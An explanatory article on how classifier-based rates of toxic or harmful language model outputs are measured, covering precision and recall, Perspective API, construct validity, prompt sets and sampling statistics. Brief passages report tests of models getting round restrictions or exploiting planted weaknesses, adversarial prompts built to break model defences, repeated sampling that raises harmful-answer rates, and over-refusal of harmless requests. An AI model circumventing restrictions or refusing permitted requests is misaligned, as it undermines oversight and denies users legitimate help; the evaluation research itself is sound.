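# Measuring How Often Language Model Outputs Are Judged Non-Normative: The Validity and Reliability of Classifier-Based Rates

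## What the flagged rate is and how it came into use

The flagged rate of a language model is the share of its outputs that an automatic classifier labels as toxic, harmful or otherwise against some rule. Researchers use it to compare models and to test whether a change in training has improved a model's behavior. AI companies publish such rates when they release a new model.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 outputs from a model and runs them through a classifier (here, any automatic system that labels or scores a text). The classifier flags 40, and the researcher reports that 4 percent of the model's outputs are non-normative.

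A reader of that sentence alone cannot tell whose norms the classifier applies, whether the prompts were everyday questions or deliberate provocations, or how bad a text had to look before the classifier flagged it. The reader also cannot tell how many of the 40 flags were mistakes or how many bad outputs the classifier missed.

A norm is an informal rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, and non-normative text describes or commits a breach of one. The term does not mean "immoral". *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines non-normative behaviour as behaviour that fails to conform to standards shared within the relevant group. A sentence in which a character forges a friend's signature is non-normative, even though it contains no insult. Toxic language is one kind of non-normative text. In most of this literature,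 it means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion.

Many classifiers give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no. The researcher picks a threshold, and texts that score above it count as flagged. A lower threshold might turn the 40 flags into 60 or 90 without any change in the language model.

### Right flags, wrong flags and misses

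To find out how often the classifier errs, the researcher needs something to compare it with. Suppose that human raters read all 1,000 outputs and judge 50 of them to be violations. The counts might then look like this:

| | Raters: violation | Raters: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier flags it** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Classifier does not flag it** | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

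The 10 outputs that the classifier flagged and the raters accepted are false positives. The 20 violations that it let through are false negatives. From the same four cells come the ratios that people use to describe a classifier:

- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of human-judged violations that the classifier flags: 30 of 50, or 60 percent.
- Specificity is the share of human-judged acceptable outputs that it leaves alone: 940 of 950, or about 99 percent.
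- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that the raters also call violations: 30 of 40, or 75 percent.

Accuracy, the share of all outputs on which the classifier and raters agree, is 97 percent here. When violations are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are, so a program that never flagged anything would still reach 95 percent on the same outputs.

The flagged rate is 4 percent and the human-judged rate is 5 percent. They are this close partly because the 10 wrong flags offset half of the 20 misses. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 20 outputs instead of 10, the two rates would have matched exactly, even though 40 of the 1,000 labels would have been wrong. A flagged rate that agrees with the human-judged rate is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is flagging the right texts.

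Most of what can go wrong with the flagged rate is a problem of reliability or validity, two terms from measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is claimed to measure. A filter that searches for swearwords is perfectly reliable on a fixed set of outputs, since it returns the same count every time. But it has poor validity as a measure of non-normative text, because it flags a news report that quotes an insult and passes a polite explanation of how to defraud a pensioner.

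### From a comic strip to a benchmark

Early work on classifying text as non-normative used *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic that has run in the American magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. Goofus always does the wrong thing and Gallant the right one, so every panel is already labeled. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the two names with pronouns so that classifiers could not infer the label from the name, then trained several classifiers on half of the sentences.

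The best classifier was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It labelled 61.4 percent of the held-out sentences correctly without training on the comic and 90.8 percent after training. Twenty human participants agreed with the comic's labels only 81.8 percent of the time. The answer key was the cartoonists' own, and the classifier had trained on several hundred examples of it, while the participants were asked for their own judgement of each sentence. The classifier's higher score therefore does not show that it was better than people at judging American manners.

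Frazier and colleagues also tested the classifier on story plots from other sources, which needed new labels. Five crowd workers judged each sentence, and the researchers discarded the sentences on which the workers disagreed too much. They kept 555 of 900 sentences from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of plots for writers, and 445 of 800 from science fiction summaries. About two fifths of the sentences therefore had no sufficiently agreed human answer for the classifier to match, and its accuracy was measured only on the rest. The researchers also acknowledged that the comic models Western, and specifically American, values. A later paper, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), added the illustrations and the task of naming the social principle that an action follows or violates.

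The 2019 classifier was meant as a starting point for teaching artificial agents how to behave. Peng and colleagues applied this kind of classifier to a language model's own writing. They had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, continue sentences from collections of stories, and they raised the training penalty whenever the classifier labelled a continuation non-normative. They then used the same classifier to count non-normative continuations before and after training, and also had crowd workers label continuations. They reported reductions of 27 to 61 percent, depending on the dataset.

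In the same year, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) studied a narrower target, toxicity, on a far larger scale in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web text, had language models continue them, and scored the results with Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit that is now due to close. Perspective's developers had trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, so the researchers were using a tool for judging people's comments to score text written by models.

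Researchers chose a classifier because of the volume of text. Gehman and colleagues scored at least 80 gigabytes of text from the data used to train language models, and they generated 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, or 2.5 million outputs for a single model. Three of them checked 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand. If three people labeled each of the 2.5 million outputs, as in the crowd-worker studies by Peng and colleagues, and each label took ten seconds, the labeling would take a total of about ten years of full-time work for one person and would have to be repeated for each new model.

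A classifier is cheaper than human raters, and it is also faster. A training method like the one Peng and colleagues used needs every sentence the model produces to be judged before the next update, and no panel of raters can keep up with that.

Reading abusive text can also harm the people who label it. In January 2023 *TIME* magazine reported on workers in Kenya who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, which wanted the labels to train a toxicity classifier. The four workers *TIME* interviewed described the work as mentally scarring. People still have to read abusive text to train and check a classifier, but far less than if they had to label every output of every model.

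In 2022, researchers at Stanford University made toxicity one of the standard measures in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that gave about thirty models the same tests. They also used Perspective to measure it. By then, tables of results routinely included a flagged rate alongside accuracy and efficiency.

Once chatbots came into wide use, developers also wanted to count answers such as polite instructions for making a weapon, which get low toxicity scores. They began using guard models and LLM judges as classifiers. A guard model is a language model that its developer has fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, was an early one. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes guard models that OpenAI released in two sizes with downloadable weights.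 An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether an output breaks a rule.

Both are more flexible than Perspective, because someone can often count a different violation by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. But the rate then depends on how those instructions are worded, so two teams using the same judge can get different rates if they describe the violation differently.

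### What developers report now

Developers now publish these figures in system cards, the documents in which they describe their tests of new models. They usually report the share of responses that passed rather than the share that was flagged.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests to which the model responded without facilitating the harm. The prompts span seven languages and 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), the rate was 94.67 percent. On the claude.ai website, with a system prompt close to the final production version, it was 99.53 percent. The failure rates were therefore 5.33 percent and 0.47 percent, an elevenfold difference for the same underlying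 model. The website version also refused 0.34 percent of harmless requests, while the version without a system prompt refused none.

Anthropic calls the grading "deliberately conservative". In one example, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but described how to inject more safely. Many such responses discouraged drug use, but the evaluation still flagged them for their procedural detail. A harm-reduction charity might consider such an answer right. The 5.33 percent therefore depends on Anthropic's threshold for flagging a response as well as on the model's behavior. Anthropic does not say in this passage what did the grading, and it refers readers to the earlier card for Claude Opus 5 for its methods.

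OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate", which measures how often the model's responses and actions are not disallowed under the company's policies. In the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI called a very similar measure "not_unsafe". The main prompt set in both cards contains conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models were handling badly, after its older tests had become too easy to show differences between models. The company warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", and advises against generally comparing scores across cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

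Two biology tests in the OpenAI card show how much the prompts matter. OpenAI ran both without its production safeguards. On the most severe requests in the standard refusal test, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded safely 94.3 percent of the time. It refused only 10.3 percent of severe biology prompts that other AI models had written specifically to break through the defences of GPT models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.8 and 98.2 percent on the two tests, an improvement of 5.5 points on the first and 87.9 on the second. A claim about how much safer the newer model is therefore needs to specify the prompts.

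The same card reports a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio had designated for refusal, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals include outright blocks and "soft" refusals, where a jury of language models judged that the response did not really answer the question. The share of harmless requests that got through also fell, from 99 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.3 percent for Astra. When SecureBio tested the older model, it noted that the answers that were not refusals varied a good deal in how risky they were. The refusal rate does not capture this variation because it counts each answer only as a refusal or a failure.

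Developers now apply the same kind of count to models' actions as well as their writing. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller tests checked whether Astra would get round a restriction or exploit a planted weakness. In each test, one configuration produced a single flagged sample, and manual review found that both flags were false positives. When violations are that rare, one false positive can account for the entire flagged rate. Reading the flagged cases takes little effort and can catch such mistakes, but it cannot find false negatives, because the classifier did not flag them.

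## Defining the violation to be counted

When OpenAI's reviewers dismissed flags as false positives, they compared the flagged behaviour with some idea of a real violation. Every flagged rate depends on such an idea, and researchers need to define it before choosing a classifier. Without a definition, nobody can call a flag right or wrong, and the rate only measures how often a program returned a certain label.

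### From a concept to a count

Political scientists have the same problem with concepts such as democracy, which people define in many ways. Adcock and Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2002), argued for separating disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how well someone has measured it. They start from the background concept, the loose collection of meanings people attach to a word. A researcher narrows it to one explicit definition, builds an instrument that applies the definition, and uses the instrument to produce scores.

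*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts this framework to language models, using text that demeans social groups as its running example. That description could cover any group and almost any slight, so the researcher first picks the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then lists the wordings that count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The researcher writes instructions for raters or trains a classifier to find those wordings only after completing these two steps.

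An explicit definition makes it easier to tell whether a complaint is about the definition or the classifier. A disabled reader might object that the list leaves out patronising praise, such as calling disabled people "inspirational". A more accurate classifier would not fix that omission, because the fault is in the definition. But if the classifier keeps missing comparisons to animals, the definition may be fine and the classifier needs work.

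Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a background concept to an instrument without defining what they want to measure. For example, a team worried about "harmful" outputs might download a toxicity classifier and report whatever it flags. Readers then have to infer what the team means by harm from the classifier's behaviour.

Social scientists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement captures an abstract concept. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat it as a matter of degree that researchers have to support with several kinds of evidence. One of their examples is software that American health programmes use to find the patients who most need extra care. The software uses each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for need. But Black patients often had less access to care, so they cost less than equally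 ill white patients, and in one such system they made up only 18 percent of the patients selected. Software like this can predict costs very well and still be a poor measure of need. Similarly, a classifier can detect toxicity accurately and still be a poor measure of whatever the researcher has used toxicity to stand for.

### Norms, toxicity and tone

In work on language models, researchers often let toxicity or negative sentiment stand in for non-normativity. Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, and it is a tempting substitute because sentiment labels are easy to come by. These made-up sentences show how the three can come apart:

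| Sentence | Non-normative | Toxic | Negative in tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain poisons the ambassador at dinner. | Yes | No | Yes |
| She cheerfully kept the wallet she had found. | Yes | No | No |
| He wept at his brother's funeral. | No | No | Yes |
| You're an idiot and nobody wants you here. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first sentence could come from a plot summary. Murder violates one of the most serious norms, but the sentence is not rude to anyone and gives a reader of crime fiction no reason to stop reading. A model that writes detective stories could therefore have a high non-normative rate and a toxic rate near zero, and both rates could be correct.

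The last sentence is itself a breach, whereas the first only describes one. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot insults customers should count only the breaches that the chatbot commits. If it also counted every murder that the chatbot described, murders from a popular crime-writing feature could far outnumber the insults.

Peng and colleagues checked how far sentiment and normativity overlap. They took 300 sentences from science fiction plot summaries and 300 that GPT-2 had generated, and labelled each one with both their norm classifier and SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates words as positive or negative. They counted a match when a normative sentence was positive or neutral, or when a non-normative sentence was negative. The labels matched for 53.08 percent of the sentences.

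That is a very weak relationship, since two unrelated labels would have matched half the time if either tool had split the sentences evenly. Both labels came from automatic tools, so some of the conflicts are probably mistakes rather than real differences between tone and norms. Even so, using SentiWordNet to count norm violations in these stories would give a very different set of sentences from using the norm classifier.

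To test whether a norm classifier has only learned to recognise gloomy language, a researcher can run it on cheerful accounts of cheating and sad accounts of kindness, like the second and third sentences in the table. Social scientists call this a check of discriminant validity, meaning that a measure of one thing should not actually measure something else. Wallach and colleagues suggest a similar check for demeaning text, using outputs that are hostile or negative but do not demean the chosen groups.

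### Perspective's definition of toxicity

Even a published definition can be hard to trace. Jigsaw publishes one for toxicity, but Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) report in *Critical Perspectives* that they could not find its original source.

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with the instructions given to the people who labelled comments for Perspective, and finds that the instructions required only one of the two conditions. Labellers could mark a crude joke among friends as toxic even if nobody would leave over it, or a polite remark if it was likely to make people leave. Perspective was therefore trained on a broader category of comments than its public definition describes.

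The idea that toxicity makes people leave is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds led them to spend less time there. They also cite studies finding that hostility towards the other side was the strongest predictor of shares on Facebook and Twitter, and that toxic Twitter conversations drew more replies than others.

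Only the first of these studies was an experiment. In the other two, a divisive topic might have caused both the hostility and the attention. The target of an insult may also leave while onlookers join in, so whether a comment drives people away depends on which people are counted. The test is even harder to apply to a language model, because when GPT-2 finishes a sentence from a web page, there is no discussion for anyone to leave.

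Perspective can also miss text that seems to fit its definition. Piedras and colleagues wrote 250 short examples, most of them meant to be toxic in ways Perspective would miss, and rated the examples themselves. Perspective gave "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" a toxicity score of 35.8 percent, and "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" 67.2 percent. The researchers had kept many of the examples because Perspective scored them low, so the set can't be used to estimate how often Perspective fails on ordinary text. The set does suggest that Perspective gives too much weight to swearing, since it rated all 18 of the harmless examples that contained swearwords as toxic.

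### The cost of a mismatch

More errors appear when researchers use a toxicity score to measure something other than toxicity. Political scientists, for example, have often used one to measure incivility among politicians. In *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025), Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of whether the tweets were uncivil. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

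F1 combines precision and recall (sensitivity) into a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. The hypothetical classifier that flagged 40 of 1,000 outputs had a precision of 75 percent and a recall of 60 percent, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Unlike accuracy, F1 does not count acceptable texts that were correctly left unflagged, so a classifier that never flags anything cannot score well.

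An F1 of 0.33 means about four mistakes, counting wrong flags and misses together, for every correct flag. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would give the same score. F1 tends to fall when violations are rare, so the scarcity of uncivil tweets may partly explain the low score. But 0.33 was the score at the best threshold, so a different threshold would not have raised it.

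This is probably because rudeness is only one part of incivility. *Quantifying the Spread of Online Incivility in Brazilian Politics* (Zhang, Amsler and colleagues, 2025) divides incivility into impoliteness, violent rhetoric, hate speech and stereotyping, and threats to democratic institutions and values. A senator who calmly proposes to ignore an election result is uncivil in the last sense without being rude. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) had already tested Perspective on news that people had rated for civility, and concluded that toxicity models were inadequate for measuring incivility in news.

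Studies still commonly use toxicity scores to measure incivility. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) argues from Perspective's definition that a toxicity classifier should be able to detect political incivility, and on that basis counts 0.8 percent of US legislators' tweets as uncivil. Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, reported a 23 percent rise in incivility over a decade, based on 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress. Hartmann and colleagues list the 2022 paper among those that use a toxicity score without acknowledging that toxicity and incivility differ. The increase may well be real, but it could be an increase in rudeness, which would tell us little about other kinds of incivility.

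Running a second classifier might not expose the problem. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two crime-prediction tools will tend to agree if both count arrests as crimes, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Detoxify, the classifier behind the 0.8 percent figure, was trained on datasets Jigsaw released for public competitions. If it agrees with Perspective, that may only mean both learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

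A definition also has to say how serious a breach must be to count. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) had a language model rate the incivility of about 13.8 million tweets by parliamentarians in 26 countries on a scale from 0 to 3. About 22 percent of the tweets showed at least some incivility. The share rated 2 or 3 was about 2.7 percent in 2017 and 5.8 percent by 2021–2022.

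The two definitions also lead to different conclusions, though either result could be reported as being about "incivility." Severe incivility more than doubled over the period, while incivility of any kind rose by about a third, from 17.9 to 23.5 percent. Politicians in stronger liberal democracies posted less severe incivility, but there was no such link for incivility in general.

### Whose norms, and how much context

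A definition must also specify which group's norms it applies. Peng and colleagues found that the classifier trained on the American comic did not transfer well to a collection of short stories about everyday life, so they gathered new labels and trained another classifier without using the comic. The people whose judgements define "non-normative" in their results therefore differ between datasets.

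It is hard to find out whose norms Perspective's scores reflect. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, and later studies found that Perspective over-flags some dialects and mentions of identity. Piedras and colleagues also object to how such classifiers combine raters' answers. If most raters are not bothered by a comment but a minority finds it threatening, the comment gets a low score, even if that minority is the group under threat.

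Raters and classifiers also need enough context to apply the norms. Peng and colleagues used a norm classifier that read one sentence at a time, which they acknowledged as a limitation. They list the generated sentence "Garibaldi slaps the door behind them and locks it behind them" as non-normative, but the sentence alone doesn't show whether Garibaldi is trapping guests or locking up prisoners. Judging sentences without context is especially difficult in stories, because heroes often lie or fight for good reasons.

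Quotation causes a similar problem because someone who repeats an insult to condemn it uses the same words as the person who first wrote it. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers have labelled such counterspeech as hateful and that they over-flag slurs reclaimed by the insulted group. Perspective cannot make these distinctions because it does not take the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation into account. It also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 words, so abuse later in a chatbot's answer would not affect the score.

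Researchers who study social media often lack this context, but those who test a language model usually have the whole prompt. They should use it, since "Two tablespoons should be enough" could be cooking advice or help with a poisoning. Even the full conversation does not settle every case. A model does not belong to any of the groups that have reclaimed a slur, so the definition has to specify whether the model may use the word at all.

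### Definitions written as prompts

Guard models address some of these objections because they accept a written policy. The researcher can write the policy to exempt quotations and fiction or to specify whose norms apply, and can supply the user's question along with the answer. The definition of a violation is also in plain language, so people who know the subject but cannot read code can dispute it. Wallach and colleagues want this kind of participation, preferably before anyone builds the instrument.

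But someone still has to write the policy. Hartmann and colleagues write that with guard models, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, and that people track changes to prompts no more carefully than they tracked changes to older classifiers. When a company writes the policy for testing its own model, it also decides what counts as a failure. The guard model may also not follow the policy, so even when the definition is clear, the researcher still has to check whether the labels match it.

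Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the prompts and settings of any language model they use to judge toxicity. If two teams reported very different rates of "violent outputs" for the same storytelling model, readers could see from the prompts that one team had counted any text that depicts violence, including murder mysteries, while the other had counted only text that encourages it.

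## Choosing prompts, sampling settings and a summary statistic

Once researchers have a written definition, they get text to apply it to by choosing prompts and deciding how the model will pick its words and how long it may continue. They then reduce thousands of scores to one number. These choices can change the rate by more than the differences between models that the researchers hope to detect.

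### The RealToxicityPrompts protocol

Much of the work on toxic outputs follows or adapts Gehman and colleagues' 2020 protocol. They took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the score range (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on). They then used the first half of each sentence as a prompt.

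Removing non-English text and very long prompts left about 99,000 prompts, averaging 12 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A prompt counted as toxic if its own score was at least 0.5, which gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective scored each continuation without the prompt.

The models generated text by nucleus sampling. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and draws one token at random from that list, favouring the more probable ones. If the model gives "hot" 50 percent, "cold" 30 percent and "salty" 15 percent after "The soup is", the next word will be one of those three.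 Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to an insult on one attempt and a harmless sentence on the next.

Gehman and colleagues deliberately oversampled toxic text for their prompt set. Half of the sentences they drew scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with about 2 percent of the documents in the web collection. An ordinary sample would have contained too few toxic prompts to study.

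The skew also affects the non-toxic prompts. About 50,000 of the full original sentences were toxic, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts were, because the toxic part of a sentence usually fell in only one half. At least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must therefore be openings of sentences that Perspective had scored as toxic. One of them is "So, I'm starting to think she's full", which contains no insult but could easily lead to one. A model's rate on these prompts does not estimate how often people would see toxic text in everyday use.

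Later researchers have often used only part of the set. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 non-toxic prompts drawn at random. The test platform in *aiXamine* (2025) uses only the toxic prompts and reports the share of completions labelled safe. Two results "on RealToxicityPrompts" may therefore have no prompts in common. A later version of Perspective also labelled only about half as many of the prompts toxic, so the split between toxic and non-toxic prompts has changed too.

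### Three statistics from the same scores

Suppose a model writes k outputs for each of N prompts, and an output counts as toxic if its score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. Researchers commonly summarise the scores in one of three ways, which Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, define side by side:

- Toxic fraction = (number of toxic outputs) / (N × k)
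- Toxicity probability = (number of prompts with at least one toxic output among k) / N
- Expected maximum toxicity = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_N) / N, where M₁ is the highest of the k scores for the first prompt, M₂ the highest for the second, and so on

The toxic fraction is the simplest form of the flagged rate. Someone estimating how many toxic outputs a moderation team would have to handle needs this number, measured on realistic prompts. Toxicity probability is more useful when a product shows several suggestions at once or a user keeps pressing "regenerate".

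Expected maximum toxicity is harder to interpret because the highest-scoring output is not necessarily the most severe, though researchers often describe the metric as a worst case. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a higher Perspective score indicates greater confidence that a text is toxic, not greater severity. A plain swearword might therefore score higher than a worse but subtler remark.

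Gehman and colleagues reported the last two statistics. For the smallest version of GPT-2, with 25 outputs per prompt, they found:

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxicity probability** | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| **Expected maximum toxicity** | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

These figures are for a small 2019 model with no safety training, but people still cite them as a baseline. The 0.48 means that nearly half of the non-toxic prompts produced a toxic output at least once in 25 attempts. It is easy to misread as the share of GPT-2's outputs that were toxic.

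The choice of statistic can also change which model looks worse. Pozzobon and colleagues reproduce results from HELM, the Stanford benchmark, which took five outputs per prompt. On toxic prompts, 10.7 percent of outputs from OpenAI's text-curie-001 were toxic (the toxic fraction), against 8.5 percent for the open model GPT-J. But text-curie-001 gave at least one toxic output on 24.7 percent of those prompts (the toxicity probability), against 27.4 percent for GPT-J.

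### How the result grows with the number of outputs

Toxicity probability and expected maximum toxicity both depend on k, because an extra output can give a prompt its first toxic result or raise its highest score but cannot do the reverse. *Aya Model* (2024) explicitly warns that both numbers rise with k. When Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-2 without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 with 25 outputs and 0.65 with 100. Most of the five models they tested passed 0.9 within 1,000 outputs.

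For toxicity probability, the growth is easy to calculate if every prompt has the same chance p of producing a toxic output. The chance that one output is acceptable is 1 − p, so the chance that all k are acceptable is (1 − p)^k. This gives:

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A toxicity probability of 0.48 with k = 25 gives p = 1 − 0.52^(1/25), or about 2.6 percent, which is roughly one toxic continuation in 39 attempts. With the same model and prompts, the toxicity probability would be about 0.12 for 5 outputs, 0.23 for 10 and 0.93 for 100.

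In the test without a prompt, every output has the same starting point, so the assumption of a single p holds. GPT-2's score of 0.33 on this test corresponds to about 1.6 percent of outputs.

Some real prompts, however, almost never lead to toxic text, and others nearly always do. The next table shows three imaginary models that all have a toxicity probability of 0.48 at 25 outputs. The row for one output also gives each model's average per-output rate.

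| Outputs per prompt | Every prompt has a rate of 2.6% | Half of prompts have a rate of 12%, the rest 0% | 48% of prompts have a rate of 100%, the rest 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

A published toxicity probability of 0.48 at k = 25 is compatible with any average per-output rate from 2.6 to 48 percent, because a prompt counts once whether it produces one toxic output or 25. The rate is 2.6 percent if toxic outputs are spread evenly over the prompts, and higher if they cluster on some of them.

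A replication gives some idea of where GPT-2 falls in that range. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one continuation per prompt with the same small GPT-2, nucleus setting and 20-token limit. Of these continuations, 4.2 percent scored above 0.5. If every prompt had that rate, the toxicity probability over 25 outputs would be 0.66, well above the 0.48 reported in 2020.

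They describe their prompts as non-toxic in some places and as a mixture in others. But even across the whole prompt set, including toxic prompts, the 2020 results average only 0.57. Some prompts were probably much riskier than others, although the comparison is rough because Perspective changed between the two studies.

GPT-3's results show how much this matters when people compare tables. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 outputs per prompt and reported a toxicity probability of 0.50 for the largest version on non-toxic prompts. HELM sampled 5 and reported 0.117 for the same model. Under the equal-rate formula, that change alone would reduce 0.50 to 0.13, so the lower figure need not mean that OpenAI had made the model less toxic.

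The close match may be partly luck, because Pozzobon and colleagues list other differences. HELM used Perspective's score for a section of the text instead of the whole. HELM's default settings could also make some models return five nearly identical continuations, making the effective number of outputs closer to one.

Researchers who keep all their scores can avoid this problem. If r of a prompt's 25 outputs were toxic, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one toxic output is

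1 − C(25 − r, k) / C(25, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a prompt with one toxic output in 25, the chance is 0.4 at k = 10. Averaging over prompts gives the toxicity probability for any k up to 25, with no need to run the model again.

### A comparison with unequal samples

That calculation would have helped with one of the original results. Gehman and colleagues also tested ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state during generation. According to the caption of their results table, the figures are for 25 outputs per prompt. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.17 with PPLM and 0.48 with plain GPT-2; on toxic prompts, it was 0.49 and 0.88.

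But PPLM took 14 seconds to write each continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2, so Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt, on 10,000 prompts. The appendix lists two further differences. PPLM ran on the medium-sized GPT-2, and it drew each token from the ten most probable ones instead of using nucleus sampling.

If every prompt had the same rate of toxic outputs, PPLM's 0.17 at 10 outputs would become 0.37 at 25. If 17 percent of prompts always produced toxic text and the rest never did, it would stay at 0.17. The comparable figure at 25 outputs lies between these two. On toxic prompts, PPLM's 0.49 at 10 outputs would likewise become a figure between 0.49 and 0.81.

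PPLM probably reduced toxicity in this test, since plain GPT-2 would have scored at least 0.23 on non-toxic prompts with 10 outputs. But the reduction could have been about a quarter, not almost two thirds as it appeared. PPLM also looks better in the table than further training on non-toxic text, which scored 0.23 with 25 outputs, but using the same number of outputs for both might have reversed that order.

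Model size matters less here. Gehman and colleagues compared the small and medium GPT-2 models and got 0.47 for both on non-toxic prompts. They did not report a similar check for the different sampling method.

When Liu and colleagues ran PPLM again with 25 outputs and nucleus sampling, its advantage almost disappeared, with a result of 0.518 against 0.520 for plain GPT-2. The number of outputs cannot explain the whole change, because it could have raised 0.17 to 0.37 at most. They also used a larger GPT-2, retrained PPLM's classifier and used different steering settings. They tested PPLM on 1,000 prompts and GPT-2 on 10,000. The two papers do not show which of these changes mattered.

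Welbl and colleagues reprinted the 10-output figures in a table that is again captioned 25 generations, and reported that their own best methods had cut the previous best results 6-fold on toxic prompts and 17-fold on non-toxic ones. The mismatch, if anything, understated their improvement, because PPLM's figures at 25 outputs would have been at least as high.

### Temperature, defaults and system prompts

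Researchers also set a temperature, which changes the model's probabilities before it draws a token. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values make unlikely tokens more probable. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test of both temperature and the number of outputs. The researchers sent harmful requests to several models without any attempt to disguise them, and counted a request as a success if at least one output was harmful. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, were:

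| Temperature | 1 output | 10 outputs | 100 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | – | – | – |
| 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |

At a temperature of 1, increasing the number of outputs from 1 to 1,000 multiplied the rate by about six. Temperature had a much smaller effect, and its direction depended on the number of outputs. Greedy decoding looked the most harmful with one output, but the higher temperature did with 100 or more.

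The table also shows that some requests are riskier than others. If every request had the same 12 percent chance of a harmful answer each time, 72 percent of requests would have had at least one harmful answer in 10 outputs, but only 31 percent did.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) helps explain the effect of temperature. On 160 harmful prompts, the share of single outputs that were harmful changed little across decoding settings, although one of the smaller models showed a clearer rise. But at higher temperatures, more prompts had a non-negligible chance of a harmful answer. If a researcher takes enough outputs per prompt and keeps the worst, a prompt with even a small chance of a harmful answer counts as much as one that always gives a harmful answer. The rate for single outputs can therefore stay almost flat as temperature rises, while the rate for repeated attempts climbs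 steeply.

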